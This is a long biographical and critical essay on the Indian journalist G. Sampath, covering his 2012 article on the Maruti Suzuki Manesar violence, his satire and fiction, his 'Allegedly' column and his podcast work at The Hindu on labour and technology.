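# G. Sampath: career and writing of a journalist at The Hindu

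## Education, DNA and Mint, and the 2012 article on the Manesar violence

G. Sampath is a Delhi-based Indian journalist, satirist and fiction writer. He has been Social Affairs Editor and Podcasts Editor at The Hindu, and is best known for "Allegedly", his satirical Sunday column there, according to *G Sampath*, a speaker's biography from the Bangalore Literature Festival. The Hindu is an English-language daily, the third-largest in India according to *An Indian View of Germany* (2016), Robert Bosch Stiftung's interview with him. Before joining The Hindu, he worked for DNA (Daily News and Analysis), an English-language newspaper launched in Mumbai in 2005, and wrote a column for Mint, a business newspaper published online as Livemint.

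He holds a master's degree in English literature from the University of Hyderabad, according to Manthan, an organiser of public talks, which does not give the year. Manthan also lists him as a former Books Editor at DNA. According to *Editing, or The Art of Choosing* (2023), Shiv Nadar University's notice for a seminar he gave, he was on DNA's launch team in Mumbai and was its "literary editor" from 2005 to 2012. The two titles almost certainly refer to the same job.

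Neither Manthan nor Shiv Nadar University dates the Mint column. It probably ran between 2012 and 2016, because the university's notice lists The Hindu, Livemint and DNA in that order, apparently most recent first, and Sampath was at The Hindu by June 2016. The order of the list is only weak evidence for these dates.

The only source for the years before 2005 is Sampath's Penguin author page, which lists jobs as a schoolteacher, an advertising copywriter and a corporate communications manager. The same sentence also lists "executive slave-driver with an HR magazine" and washing machine salesman. The blurb is comic, which suits a writer who published a book of humour in 2013, but it is not a reliable basis for a chronology.

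Sampath told Robert Bosch Stiftung in 2016 that he had been writing about labour, human rights and caste in India. The main early example is *Can India Inc. face the truth about the Manesar violence?* (Sampath, 2012), a long polemic about a car factory. ("India Inc." is newspaper shorthand for corporate India.) DNA published the article with a byline that calls him an independent writer based in Delhi, so he had apparently left the staff by then, which fits the university's end date of 2012.

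### The violence of 18 July 2012

Maruti Suzuki, a subsidiary of Japan's Suzuki Motor, is India's largest carmaker. One of its plants is in Manesar, in the state of Haryana, near Delhi. On 18 July 2012, a dispute there over one suspended worker turned into an attack on managers. Awanish Kumar Dev, the human resources manager, died. Bidwai (2012) writes in *Industrial relations at their worst* that attackers broke Dev's legs and that, unable to move, he suffocated in the smoke when parts of the plant burned. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reported that nearly 100 managers and supervisors were injured and that the company then locked the workforce out.

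Accounts of almost everything else differ. Knowledge at Wharton described a mob of more than 3,000 workers. Bidwai counted about 1,000 permanent and 2,000 contract workers at the plant, so a mob that size would have had to include every worker from every shift and some outsiders. *Don't turn Gurgaon into a Faridabad* (2012) quotes Dev's widow, who spoke of a hundred attackers.

Accounts also differ on how the quarrel began. Sampath writes that a floor supervisor allegedly mistreated Jiyalal, a Dalit worker (Dalits belong to castes once treated as untouchable), and that the company suspended Jiyalal but took no action against the supervisor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it was the worker who misbehaved with the supervisor. Frontline's *Out of gear* (2012) mentions an alleged casteist remark, while Firstpost's *Caste theory to explain Manesar violence may be bunkum* disputes the caste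 explanation. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India: 13 workers sentenced to life imprisonment*, the argument was about the hiring of low-paid temporary employees.

Sampath's article focuses on those temporary employees, called contract workers, who work for a labour contractor rather than the factory's owner. They may work on the same assembly line as permanent employees, but they usually earn less, and the factory can stop using them without dismissing any of its own employees.

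### Sampath's argument

Sampath begins with financial figures that two researchers, Prasenjit Bose and Sourindra Ghosh, had published in The Hindu. Maruti Suzuki's profits rose by 2,200% from 2001-02 to 2010-11, and the chief executive's pay rose by 419% from 2007-08 to 2010-11. Productivity rose by 400% between 1992 and 2000, while the workforce grew by 65%. From 2007 to 2011, workers' real wages rose by 5.5% and consumer prices by 50%. Sampath calls the result "extreme exploitation".

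The figures are less conclusive than they look. A rise of 2,200% means that profits multiplied by 23, or grew about 42% a year, but Sampath gives no amounts in rupees, and a bad year in 2001-02 would inflate the percentage. Knowledge at Wharton notes that a new managing director took over in 2007, the base year for the pay figure, and a part-year salary would exaggerate the rise. The productivity figure stops twelve years before the violence.

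The wage comparison is muddled. "Real" wages already allow for inflation. If real wages rose 5.5%, workers could buy slightly more in 2011 than in 2007, and comparing that increase with the 50% rise in prices counts inflation twice. If Sampath meant the wages actually paid, buying power fell by about 30%. Although he wrote "real", he probably meant wages paid, which suits the contrast he is drawing.

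Even on a cautious reading, profits and top pay grew far faster than wages. Whether that amounts to exploitation depends on what share the workers were due, which can't be determined from percentages. Company-wide figures also can't explain why violence broke out at one plant on a particular day.

Sampath seems to know this, because he moves quickly to the shop floor, where his evidence is stronger. He reports that about 65% of the Manesar workforce was not permanent, counting apprentices, trainees and contract workers. Bidwai's head count gives 67%, so the proportion looks right. A permanent worker earned at most 17,000 rupees a month and a contract worker at most 7,000, or about 41% as much. The chief executive earned 24.5 million rupees a year, roughly what 290 contract workers earned at the top rate. These pay figures are stronger evidence than the growth rates because they compare people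 in the same company at nearly the same time.

Sampath writes that a worker got two breaks of seven and a half minutes in an eight-hour shift. He had to run 150 metres for tea and a snack and another 400 metres to the toilet, eat while relieving himself, and get back to the line in time or risk losing half a day's pay. Deccan Herald's *Beyond Manesar mayhem* gives a slightly different timetable, with one break of about seven minutes and a lunch break of about 30 minutes, which Sampath doesn't mention. It supports his account of the rushed seven-minute break, though, and also reports pay cuts. Sampath adds that a couple of days' leave could cost a worker nearly half a month's salary.

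His legal claim needs more correction. The Contract Labour (Regulation and Abolition) Act of 1970 lets the government prohibit contract labour in a given process after consulting an advisory board. He argues that the Act itself bars companies from using contract labour for work that goes on all year, that the factory needs, and that could keep a considerable number of full-time workers busy. Making cars at a car plant meets all of those tests, but the Act only lists them among the things the government should consider when deciding on a prohibition. Without a prohibition, the practice can be lawful even when it goes against the Act's purpose.

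Oddly, Sampath has the material for a better argument but uses it elsewhere. He reports that Haryana had never set up the board that the Act requires. Without a board to consult, the state could not properly issue a prohibition. If he is right about the board, the state failed before the company did, and the accusation of routine lawbreaking becomes one of official neglect.

He then turns from Maruti Suzuki to the National Capital Region, the belt of cities and factories around Delhi. He writes that on average only 15% of factory workers there were permanent, and in many factories as few as 5%. He adds that some plants ran a "night shift" from 9am to 1am and a "full night shift" from 9am to 5am, with work resuming at nine. He cites no source for any of this. If the average is right, Maruti Suzuki's plant relied less on temporary labour than the average factory in the region, with 65% of its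 workers non-permanent compared with 85%. It also ran eight-hour shifts. This is a difficulty for his argument, because if contract labour and long hours were enough to cause a killing, it should have happened at another factory.

A fight over a union set Manesar apart. The workers wanted an independent union to replace one that Sampath describes as a company union. They confronted the management in June, September and October 2011, each time without violence. In October they registered the Maruti Suzuki Employees' Union, and that same month the management reportedly paid its leaders to leave. The workers then formed another, the Maruti Suzuki Workers' Union, which spent 2012 negotiating over wages, transport, leave and the speed of the assembly line, but made almost no progress. When the company suspended Jiyalal, members expected the union to win his job back, but it couldn't.

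Other writers back up most of this history. Knowledge at Wharton describes a 13-day strike in June 2011, a 33-day standoff after it, another strike in October, and allegations of a payout. Sehgal (2012), in *India: 'Manesar Workers are the Villains'*, traces months of anger to management's refusal to recognise an elected union and to an unmet demand for equal pay for equal work. The claim that blocked negotiation led to rage is therefore well supported.

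Sampath doesn't adequately explain how rage led to the events of 18 July. The management blamed the workers, and the workers said that the management had sent in hundreds of bouncers to attack them. Sampath concedes that nobody seems to know exactly what happened, and borrows a labour activist's Hindi phrase that means, roughly, doing it, having it done and letting it happen. Yet a few paragraphs later he is sure that the violence was neither rational nor premeditated, and that it was a "workers' revolt". If nobody knew what had happened, he couldn't know that there was no plan. His only argument is that the workers gained nothing and were now hiding from the police, but that could also have happened if they had planned the violence and the plan had failed.

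He closes with four lessons. The first is that unions were losing relevance because they could represent only permanent workers. The second is that the state and the companies were working together against labour. The third is that the new factory workers were young, held technical diplomas, used the internet and cared more about dignity than about jobs that were never really theirs. The fourth is that capitalism could not last without independent unions, which he concludes from the decades between the New Deal and the arrival of Reagan and Thatcher.

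Dev's widow asked why 50 policemen at the scene had done nothing while workers attacked the managers. If the police existed to protect employers, as Sampath claims, they would presumably have stepped in. The understaffed labour department and missing board he describes are better evidence that the state had stopped doing its job than that it was colluding with the company.

Sampath's claims about unions are better supported. A New Left Review account of later strikes around Manesar also found that the contract system made it nearly impossible to organise workers. But according to that account, most workers responded by slowing down, calling in sick, refusing overtime, or taking a bus home to their village and never coming back. Sampath thought that such treatment was "bound to trigger unrest at some point", but it mostly produced turnover, which managers treated as a cost of doing business.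 He lists earlier conflicts, at Honda, Rico Auto and Pricol among others, but they were not all of the same kind. At Honda in 2005, according to Deccan Herald, the injured were about 150 workers whom the police had beaten with canes.

Sampath calls the violence ghastly and says that it served no purpose. He also tells employers that contempt for workers might lead to "the death of one of your managers". Bidwai also criticised the company, for demonising its whole workforce, but he first condemned the killing "without ifs and buts". Sampath's line reads uncomfortably close to a warning, and it loses him readers whom his real concessions to employers might have persuaded. He grants nearby that India's labour law was a mess, with about 55 central laws and more than 100 state ones, and that the rule requiring larger firms to get government approval before layoffs deserved debate.

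### The company's account and the trial

In a statement that Knowledge at Wharton quotes, Maruti Suzuki denied that the Manesar violence was an "industrial relations" problem over wages or working conditions. Its chairman, R.C. Bhargava, asked the government to treat it as a criminal case, not an industrial dispute.

The two accounts conflict less than either side implied. A killing is a crime whatever the wages were, and a court can try the killers without asking why so many of their colleagues were angry. But the company also denied that labour problems had caused the violence, and its own conduct undercut that denial. After the violence, it promised to stop using contract workers in core production, the practice Sampath had put "at the heart of this whole mess". It had little reason to promise this if it saw no labour problem. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, also named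 the treatment of contract workers as a major concern.

Frontline reported that by 2 August 2012 ten leaders of the Maruti Suzuki Workers' Union, including its president and general secretary, had been arrested and had appeared in a Gurgaon court. Laul's *What Really Happened At Maruti* (2013) reported 147 arrests and 2,000 dismissals a year on. In 2017 the trial court convicted 31 workers, sentencing 13 of them to life in prison, and acquitted 117, nearly four in five of the defendants. Some of those acquitted had spent years in custody. The convictions support the company's view that particular people committed crimes that day, but the acquittals count heavily against the picture of a murderous workforce, which Sampath had set out to dispute in his first sentence.

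Frontier, a Kolkata weekly, reprinted his article the same year and named a website as its source, but the article had appeared earlier in DNA. The South Asia Citizens Wire archive holds Sampath's full text under the date 5 August 2012 and credits the newspaper. Adve (2012), in *Fwd: Maruti*, sent the same text to a mailing list a day later, with its address on DNA's site. Sampath twice says the violence happened "last week", so he probably wrote the article in late July.

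## Satire and fiction: two books, an anthology and the column "Allegedly"

In 2013, Penguin Viking published *How to Make Enemies and Offend People*, a 206-page collection of comic columns that Sampath had written over several years. Many of them probably first appeared in DNA, where he worked for most of that time.

The book begins with quarrels between a husband and wife, then turns to the economy and the state. Rosamma Thomas, who reviewed it for Business Standard, mentions pieces on why traffic jams might be desirable, on whether the Bollywood actor Ajay Devgn needs a bra, and on the Radia tapes (leaked recordings of a corporate lobbyist's phone calls, which caused a scandal in 2010). The narrator finds economics so arousing that he worries about "premature quantitative easing". Sampath dedicates the book to freedom of speech and the right to offend, but Thomas found no real enmity in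 it.

"The ten qualities of a model employee" comes closest to the subject of the Manesar article. The model employee never asks for leave or a raise. The list ends with his death on the day he is due to retire, or earlier if he has first served three months' notice.

The joke takes ordinary workplace rules and removes their limits. Real employers prefer staff who take little leave, and they ask for notice. A retired worker is no longer useful to the company and may cost it a pension, so the perfect worker dies on the day he retires. A notice period gives the company time to find a replacement, and since the rule makes no exception for death, he serves his notice for that too. A reader may notice that the demands were unreasonable well before they became impossible. In the Manesar article, Sampath needed pay figures and a legal argument to criticise the demands on real workers. The list can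 criticise such demands without that evidence, but it can't show how any real company behaves.

Thomas thought the list belonged on office walls. She called satire "quite his forte" and recommended the book "for sheer delight", though in small doses. She criticised the editing because one narrator makes a discovery "one morning in July this year" and no note gives the year, which is a fair objection to a book of topical humour. Without dates, readers also can't tell whether Sampath wrote the list before or after the violence at Manesar, and so whether his jokes about work led to his serious writing on labour or followed it.

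The publisher classed the book as non-fiction. Thomas disagreed because Sampath was making up stories, many of them about his wife. She was right. The husband in these columns is a comic first-person narrator whose life Sampath invents to suit the joke. Thomas also concluded from the couple's quarrels that the real marriage must be old and solid, but invented quarrels are poor evidence for that.

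### *The Pleasure Principle* and *Autoplay*

Sampath also edited an anthology, *The Pleasure Principle: The Amaryllis Book of Erotic Stories*, for the publisher Amaryllis. It probably appeared in the mid-2010s, though neither Scroll.in, which ran an extract from his introduction, nor the bookseller Blackwell's gives the year. In the introduction, Sampath mentions E.L. James, whose *Fifty Shades of Grey* appeared in 2011. He also jokes that India needs erotic stories more than it needs foreign investment or good governance, both of which Narendra Modi had promised before he became prime minister in 2014.

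Sampath commissioned new stories from fifteen writers for the book. He avoided specialists in erotica because he wanted to embarrass people who think serious writers shouldn't bother with it. The subjects include an elderly widower's yearnings, a nanny's encounter with a baker in a Croatian patisserie, online lust that goes offline, and the sex tapes of ancient gods.

Sampath told the writers to describe the emotional landscape of sex. He was drawing on the American poet and essayist Audre Lorde, for whom the erotic involves deep feeling and pornography offers sensation without it. He argues that pornography now shapes how millions of people relate to their own bodies, and that publishing erotic fiction in India is therefore a political act. He also mentions in passing managers who tell their staff to keep feelings out of decisions. This complaint resembles the one behind the model employee,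 whose employer wants the work but isn't interested in the person doing it.

Nine of the fifteen writers were women, which he says suggests that the erotic is primarily a female realm, but this is weak evidence. He hadn't planned the ratio, but he chose whom to approach, so it may only reflect his taste and his contacts. The ratio is also not striking, because if a coin toss had decided each writer's sex, nine or more would have been women about three times in ten.

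His own fiction followed in 2017, when HarperCollins published *Autoplay: Not-so Stories*. It contains 14 stories in two groups, "Spirit" and "Flesh". According to the blurb, they take place in the "futuristic, semi-dystopian Hindu Aryan Republic of India". The name suggests a country that has given up its secular constitution and defines itself by religion and race.

Some of the stories stay close to the present. In "The Developer", which is set in the future, a builder puts up the Taj Mahal of public toilets. He gets his permits quickly because the prime minister, who has ruled for decades, loves public toilets. Modi had launched a national toilet-building campaign in 2014, and the story satirises how business gets done under a leader with a pet project.

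Another story takes the form of a matrimonial advertisement, a standard feature of Indian newspapers, but runs to six pages. The groom, a philosophy graduate of Vladivostok Technical University, wants a demure bride who "should not fall sick more than twice a year". As with the model employee, Sampath has the groom's family describe the role of a wife as a job, with a limit on sick leave.

Machines play a part in at least two of the stories. The first in the book has androids, human clones and the remaining humans, along with a face serum that takes 60 years off its user, so a 25-year-old could vanish into a previous birth. In the second, a man sitting on a toilet reads about a murder and loses his mind, which slides into the bowl. He then repeatedly calls a Mind Recovery Helpline, which is automated like a bank's phone line.

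This is weak evidence that technology is a major theme of the book. The blurb for the audiobook, Storytel's *Autoplay* (2018), lists technology as a theme alongside marriage, adolescence, love, terrorism and consumerism. The title sounds like a setting on a video site, but the title story is about illness and death.

The Deccan Herald reviewer found the collection funny, bizarre and mostly worth the time, but had large reservations. The reviewer complained that some paragraphs ran on for pages, that some sentences "savage grammar", and that the first and last stories were baffling. The main objection was to "the preponderance of some pointless porn", which was awkward for Sampath because he had firmly distinguished the erotic from the pornographic.

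Sampath may not have meant these stories to be erotic. The blurb promises disgust among other emotions, and the reviewer guessed that a story about terrorists armed with bodily fluids might be a perverse satire on Gandhian non-violence. But "The Developer" opens with about four pages of bedroom talk, and the reviewer was still put off by it when the story reached the builder and his permits. If Sampath mainly wanted to satirize power, the opening weakened the satire.

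The reviewer's favourite was one of the least outlandish stories. A schoolboy, identified only as "roll number 27", studies through the night for his Class 11 exams but can't take anything in. Meanwhile, the national topper has scored 100 in four subjects and a disappointing 97 in English. Sampath barely exaggerates, since top marks in Indian school exams do come close to 100%. The story offers no solution. The reviewer, who was "totally moved", read it as an indictment of the school system.

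### The column

The column "Allegedly" is named after the word newspapers use when they report an accusation without vouching for it. Sampath was writing satire for The Hindu by April 2018, and the column was running under that name in the spring of 2021.

"My interview with PJ" (2018) shows how his satire works. On 18 April 2018, Modi took questions on stage at Central Hall Westminster in London from Prasoon Joshi, a Bollywood lyricist, before an audience largely from Britain's Indian community. Sampath names neither man but leaves plenty of clues. His narrator is also in London, where a well-known Bollywood lyricist, "popularly known as PJ" (also Indian slang for "poor joke"), interviews him before Indians who live abroad. Joshi also headed India's film certification board, and the narrator snaps at PJ, "What are you? Censor Board chief?" The narrator's triumphs date from "the past four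 years", about as long as Modi had been in office.

Sampath's main device is to put a journalist in the prime minister's place. Praise that an audience might accept for a national leader becomes ridiculous when applied to a journalist. The narrator says he dislikes talking about himself, then lists virtues such as being a "selfless human being" and a "ruthless patriot". He has just won a UNESCO prize for a South Asian journalist who is bald, speaks Tamil, is taller than 180 cm, likes curd rice and has a cow-shaped mole behind his left ear, criteria that only he could meet. The joke targets a hoax message, widely spread in India in 2016, which claimed that UNESCO had named Modi the world's best prime minister.

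The narrator phrases most of his boasts as modesty, which lets him praise himself while seeming to decline praise. He claims to scale the heights of his profession every day, but only as a servant of the Indian reader. He is "truly humbled" to be god's gift to the people of India. He answers "In one word, humility" when PJ asks for the secret of his greatness.

The narrator agrees to the interview because PJ is famous for tough questions, and insists that it be unscripted. PJ then asks, "Do you sometimes worry that you may actually be greater than you already are?" Later the narrator explains the secret of his greatness before PJ has asked about it. PJ points out that this was the answer to his next unscripted question, wonders why a question should always come before its answer, and asks it anyway. Sampath uses this slip to suggest that the interview is scripted. He offers no evidence that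 Modi had seen Joshi's questions in advance, so the column supports only the weaker charge that they were so flattering that it didn't matter whether he had.

The satire is sharpest when the narrator asks PJ what the letter A stands for. PJ tries "Apple" and "Adult", and then "Adani? Ambani?", the surnames of two of India's richest businessmen, whom Modi's opponents often accuse him of favouring. The narrator dismisses the guess because the answer is "Atman", the soul. The one subject on which a tough interviewer might have pressed him comes up only as a wrong answer. When PJ finally raises the narrator's critics, their only complaint is that he doesn't promote himself enough. The narrator replies that promotion is a job for the "bhakts", or devotees, a common nickname for Modi's most ardent supporters.

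The life story in the column is invented. The narrator says that as a teenager he sold filter coffee outside Stella Maris College, a women's college in Chennai. This parodies Modi's account of selling tea at a railway station as a boy. The prize and the advice Roger Federer gave the narrator in 2007 are also invented. A few smaller details may be true of Sampath, but the column isn't evidence for them.

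A.S. Panneerselvan, The Hindu's readers' editor, wrote about "Allegedly" during India's second wave of Covid-19 in 2021. In a column dated 23 April, Sampath had reasoned that "if you move faster than a coronavirus, it can never catch you", and proposed absurd ways for citizens to protect the "positive narrative" about the government. On 9 May, Sampath turned to the shortage of medical oxygen. Panneerselvan compared Sampath's humour to Charlie Chaplin's, because the reader laughs first and then stops to think. This is praise from a colleague, but Panneerselvan also saw a difficulty for the column. Satire of this kind depends on a gap between what officials say and what the satirist makes up, and he thought the government was closing it. He wrote that the Solicitor General's statements in court about oxygen and migrant workers would have made sense only as an attempt to rival "Allegedly". He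 added that relief had to come from the government, since no humourist could provide it.

The Hindu satirised work again in late 2023, after Narayana Murthy, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, called on young Indians that October to work 70 hours a week. Lim (2023) reported the remark in Fortune alongside similar demands from other employers, including Jack Ma's "996" schedule of 9am to 9pm, six days a week. The Hindu's response, *Working 70 hours a week is nothing, it’s all about the mindset*, has no byline in the copy on the website Webjosh. It is probably Sampath's, since its narrator boasts just as PJ's guest does, but the resemblance isn't proof.

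This narrator says he worked 70 hours a week as a baby. His personal best is 170 hours, although a week has only 168. He credits his "mindset", by which he means not caring about petty things like salary, and says a person with the right mindset would work 170 hours for 17 hours' pay. The model employee had the same attitude, but this narrator is proud of it and wants everyone else to share it.

The satirist then objects that Murthy's idea is impractical because there may not be 70 hours of work to do. Many Indians have no job, and the narrator advises them to get one immediately. He says those who do have jobs would finish everything by Wednesday and make their bosses look stupid. He proposes stretching the workday from eight hours to twelve by taking a 40-minute break to watch a web series after every 40 seconds of work, which would leave about twelve minutes of work in the day.

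## At The Hindu: editing, podcasts, and writing on labour and technology

Sampath was working at The Hindu by June 2016, though the date he joined is unknown. He was Social Affairs Editor by March 2022, according to the credits of an episode he hosted of the paper's *In Focus* podcast, about the Punjab state election. The credits of The Hindu's *Noida protest*, an episode about factory workers near Delhi, still gave him that title in April 2026.

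His other title, Podcasts Editor, comes from his undated Bangalore Literature Festival biography. The biography is probably from the mid-2020s, because one of his festival sessions was with the journalist Pallavi Aiyar on *Travels in the Other Place*, one of her more recent books. It is unclear when he took on the podcasts or whether he still runs them.

Manthan's *G Sampath, Author & Journalist* lists his subjects as the social side of public policy, politics, culture and technology, along with labour rights, welfare and caste conflict. He did not mention technology when he named his subjects in 2016, but he was explaining his interest in refugees and had no reason to give a full list.

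### Three months in Germany

In 2016 Sampath spent three months in Germany as one of eight Indian journalists on the Media Ambassadors India-Germany programme. The group began with a training seminar at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, and Sampath then spent time at the news magazine Der Spiegel. His interview with Robert Bosch Stiftung, the foundation behind the programme, took place during the stay.

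He said German publications had far more resources for gathering news, while Indian newsrooms followed the daily news cycle and rarely put a team on a story for three months. He also thought German journalism had kept higher ethical standards, and he credited the country's press council and its public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF. Other German outlets couldn't stray far from the standards those two set, whereas Indian outlets could get away with reporting that was close to "tendentious and mischievous".

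The press council explains less than he suggests, since India has one too and neither council can do much more than reprimand a newspaper. Public broadcasting is a better explanation, because German households fund it through a compulsory fee, while India's public broadcaster depends on the government for much of its money. Resources don't guarantee accuracy either. Der Spiegel had an unusually large fact-checking department, yet in 2018 it admitted that one of its star reporters, Claas Relotius, had been inventing material for years.

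Sampath also blamed ownership. He said the businessmen who own Indian newspapers and television channels might also own "a mining or a packaging company", and that those interests interfere with editorial work. He named nobody, but his old newspaper, DNA, belonged to the Essel Group, which also controlled the packaging company Essel Propack, a large maker of toothpaste tubes. DNA did publish his long attack on Maruti Suzuki, so an owner with other businesses doesn't suppress all criticism of business. But a maker of toothpaste tubes has little at stake in a car factory, and an article about one of Essel's own plants would have been a harder test.

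He chose to write about refugees after seeing the photograph of a drowned child that ran on front pages around the world in 2015. He saw the subject as one of international social justice, because political decisions, some of them made above the national level, turn people into refugees. He wanted to put "a name and a face" to the numbers and to learn how refugees were finding work. He said nobody could really be integrated without a job and while living on state support. This test was hard to apply in 2016, when German law barred asylum seekers from working for at least their first three months and often gave other job applicants priority after that.

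In Germany he learned that opposition to refugees was stronger in the east. The results of state elections that March support this. The anti-immigration party Alternative for Germany won 24% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, in the east, and 15% in Baden-Württemberg, in the west.

He had also not known how hard a time German journalists were having. Anti-immigration marchers had revived the insult "Lügenpresse", or "lying press". Sampath thought that most of the media and the chancellor, Angela Merkel, had been "on the right side of history" in welcoming refugees, and that the insult came from Germans who disagreed. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for ARD and ZDF as models of objectivity, since an objective broadcaster would not take a side on whether to welcome refugees. Some of the distrust also had a better basis than he allowed. In January 2016 ZDF apologised for omitting the New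 Year's Eve sexual assaults in Cologne from a main evening bulletin. The police's suspects included many recent migrants.

### In Focus and the Noida protest

No signed article by Sampath on artificial intelligence has been found. The best evidence of how he has covered labour and technology in recent years is The Hindu's podcast In Focus. In each episode, a journalist from the paper interviews one or two guests, usually for 20 to 50 minutes.

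Several journalists host the podcast. The Hindu released 20 episodes between 17 September and 7 October 2025, and Sampath hosted four of them, on a law on Muslim charitable endowments, American work visas, a defence pact between Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, and how parents can tell whether an International Baccalaureate school suits their child. In April 2026 he hosted one on the failure of peace talks between the United States and Iran. Labour and technology are therefore a small part of his podcast work.

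A host's questions are also weaker evidence of his views than a signed article, because they show only what he or his producers thought worth asking. Episodes with other hosts don't show even that. One of these is a January 2023 episode on AI and jobs, which The Hindu credits to K. Bharat Kumar, a business editor.

The Noida episode is the closest to his article on Manesar. Noida is an industrial city on the other side of Delhi, in Uttar Pradesh. According to The Hindu, factory workers in the region had been agitating for better wages since February 2026. On 13 April, a pay protest in Noida turned violent. Around 50 vehicles burned, and police charged the crowd with canes and arrested more than 300 workers. Many were still in jail when the episode came out.

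In the episode, Sampath and his guest, Shreya Ghosh of the Centre for Struggling Trade Unions, discuss why labour disputes are treated as a "law and order" issue and how hard it is for Indian workers to protest peacefully. Maruti Suzuki's chairman had wanted the Manesar violence treated as a criminal matter.

The Uttar Pradesh government largely agreed with the chairman. Its labour minister, Anil Rajbhar, called the violence a "well-planned conspiracy" against development and law and order, according to The Wire's *Too Little, Too Late*. He said agencies were looking into a possible link to Pakistan and mentioned recent arrests of terrorism suspects in Noida and Meerut, both in the state.

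The police had to investigate the burned vehicles, but Rajbhar was alleging a plan, and agencies still looking into a link haven't established one. Two months of wage protests are enough to explain why angry workers were on the streets that day, though not who started the fires. The government also responded with wage rises and welfare promises, which would be a strange way to respond to a foreign plot. The Wire argues that the government was trying to look like the workers' protector while treating their protests as suspect.

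Ghosh was the only guest, so nobody on the episode made the case for the arrests. A police officer or an employer could have said what evidence there was against the 300 and whether anyone had tried to negotiate before 13 April.

### The Labour Codes

The episode also covers what India's four new Labour Codes had done in practice. The codes took effect in November 2025 and replaced 29 central laws, including the 1970 Act on contract labour that Sampath had relied on in his Manesar article. Telangana Today's editorial *India's labour reforms with caveats* (2025) calls the codes' aims of minimum wages, wider social security and simpler rules for employers laudable. It also lists the unions' objections that employers could dismiss workers at will and turn permanent jobs into fixed-term ones, that the factory working day would rise from nine hours to twelve, and that unions would lose members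 as companies hired more people on contract.

Some of these objections go too far. The codes keep an eight-hour day, and the longer hours match those that one state, Maharashtra, approved separately in September 2025. "At will" is also too strong. Factories with 100 or more workers once needed government permission for layoffs, and the codes raise that threshold to 300. Smaller factories can now lay people off more easily but still owe them notice and compensation. Sampath had granted in 2012 that the permission rule deserved debate.

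The objection to fixed-term jobs depends on who would take them. A fixed-term worker is on the factory's own payroll and has a legal right to the same wages as a permanent colleague doing the same work. Such a job would have been a step down for a permanent worker at Manesar, but a large pay rise for a contract worker there, who earned 41% of a permanent worker's pay.

The new law on contract labour is closer to what Sampath had mistakenly believed the old one to be. It directly prohibits contract labour in a company's core activities, without a state government having to act first. But it makes an exception where contractors ordinarily do the work. If Sampath's figures for the Delhi region were right, most factories there could qualify for that exception, so the law may protect contract labour most where it is most common.

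The unions' fear of losing members is the best founded, and Sampath had raised the same worry in his Manesar article.

### Platforms, visas and AI

Sampath has also hosted an episode on the power of technology companies. In September 2024 he spoke to Jyoti Panday of the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology about the Brazilian Supreme Court's decision to block Elon Musk's social network X. According to The Hindu, the episode covers whether the ban was censorship, as Musk claimed, whether the American owner of a platform should back a political faction in another country, whether a multinational can operate somewhere without obeying local law, and what India could learn from the case.

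Most of these questions put Musk on the defensive. The best argument on his side is that governments can use local law to censor. The Brazilian order threatened heavy daily fines for ordinary people who got around the block. The Indian government also orders platforms to take down posts and accounts, often in secret, and in 2023 an Indian court fined X, then called Twitter, for the way it had resisted such orders. If foreign platforms always had to comply, a government could use that rule to silence its critics as easily as to restrain a billionaire.

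Two other episodes cover both technology and labour. On 22 September 2025, days after Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on the H-1B visa for skilled foreign workers, Sampath interviewed the journalist Tanul Thakur about the visa programme, whose main beneficiaries are Indian software workers. They discussed whether the programme is a "scam" that harms both Indian and American workers, and whether it had raised unemployment among American IT graduates, as Trump claimed.

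Thakur gives his answer in the subtitle of his book, *Exiled Americans, Enslaved Indians, and the Systemic Abuse of the H-1B Programme*. His charge has some basis, because an H-1B holder who loses his job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. That puts him in a poor position to demand a raise, and an employer who can pay him less has a reason to prefer him to an American. Many H-1B holders also work in a client's office while an outsourcing company pays them, which resembles contract labour at Manesar, though at far higher wages. But "enslaved" is an exaggeration, because H-1B workers can change employers and the law sets a minimum for their pay.

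The Hindu's description of the episode also wrongly calls the charge an addition to the "annual fee". The White House had already said that it was a one-time charge on new applications. For a worker who stays six years, an annual charge would total $600,000 instead of $100,000.

AI comes up directly in *What do tech disruption and stagnant wages mean for India’s middle class?*, an episode Sampath hosted for The Hindu in spring 2026. His guest was Saurabh Mukherjea, an investment manager and the lead author of *Breakpoint: The Crisis of the Middle Class and the Future of Work*. The book argues that three things have broken the model of consumption-led growth that had enriched the middle class since 1991: technology has stopped the creation of white-collar jobs, wages have stagnated, and household debt has soared. One question in the episode is whether AI will bring "total collapse" or a positive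 transformation.

Artha Global's *Breakpoint*, a summary of another conversation with two of the book's authors, explains how technology enters the argument. Cheap equity capital, meaning money that investors put into companies in exchange for shares, has made automation more attractive than hiring. Suppose a system costs 10 million rupees, needs no upkeep, and replaces staff who cost one million a year. If investors want a 12% annual return, the system has to earn them 1.2 million a year, so the company should keep the staff. If they will accept 8%, it has to earn only 800,000, and the staff lose their jobs. On this account, the threat to workers comes partly from the stock market and could ease if share prices fell.

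Some of the episode's numbers are less reliable than its argument. It puts graduate unemployment at 29%, which is almost certainly the International Labour Organization's 2022 figure for graduates under 30. That figure leaves out most graduates, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that year. It shows that Indian graduates were already struggling to find work, but AI can't have been the cause.

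The claim that household debt exceeds American and Chinese levels is wrong on the usual measure. Indian households owe about 40% of national output, against roughly 60% in China and 70% in the United States. The claim can be true only on a narrower measure, such as debt excluding home loans. Artha Global also describes wages as shrinking in real terms, but gives a growth rate of 0.4% a year. If that rate already allows for inflation, real wages grew slightly. Artha Global probably means that it doesn't, in which case they fell sharply. Sampath's Manesar article had the same problem with the word "real".

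AI systems can now finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, which plainly endangers a country that sells software services to the world. It is harder to say how many jobs will be lost. Cheaper software may bring in more orders, and Artha Global reports that the authors also see hopeful signs, including a possible revival of manufacturing and new AI companies in India's smaller cities.

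The people in this episode are also much better off than the workers in Noida. The middle class in the book consists of roughly 40 million households that pay income tax, according to the Carnegie Endowment, or about one Indian household in eight. A contract worker at Manesar earned far too little to pay income tax.
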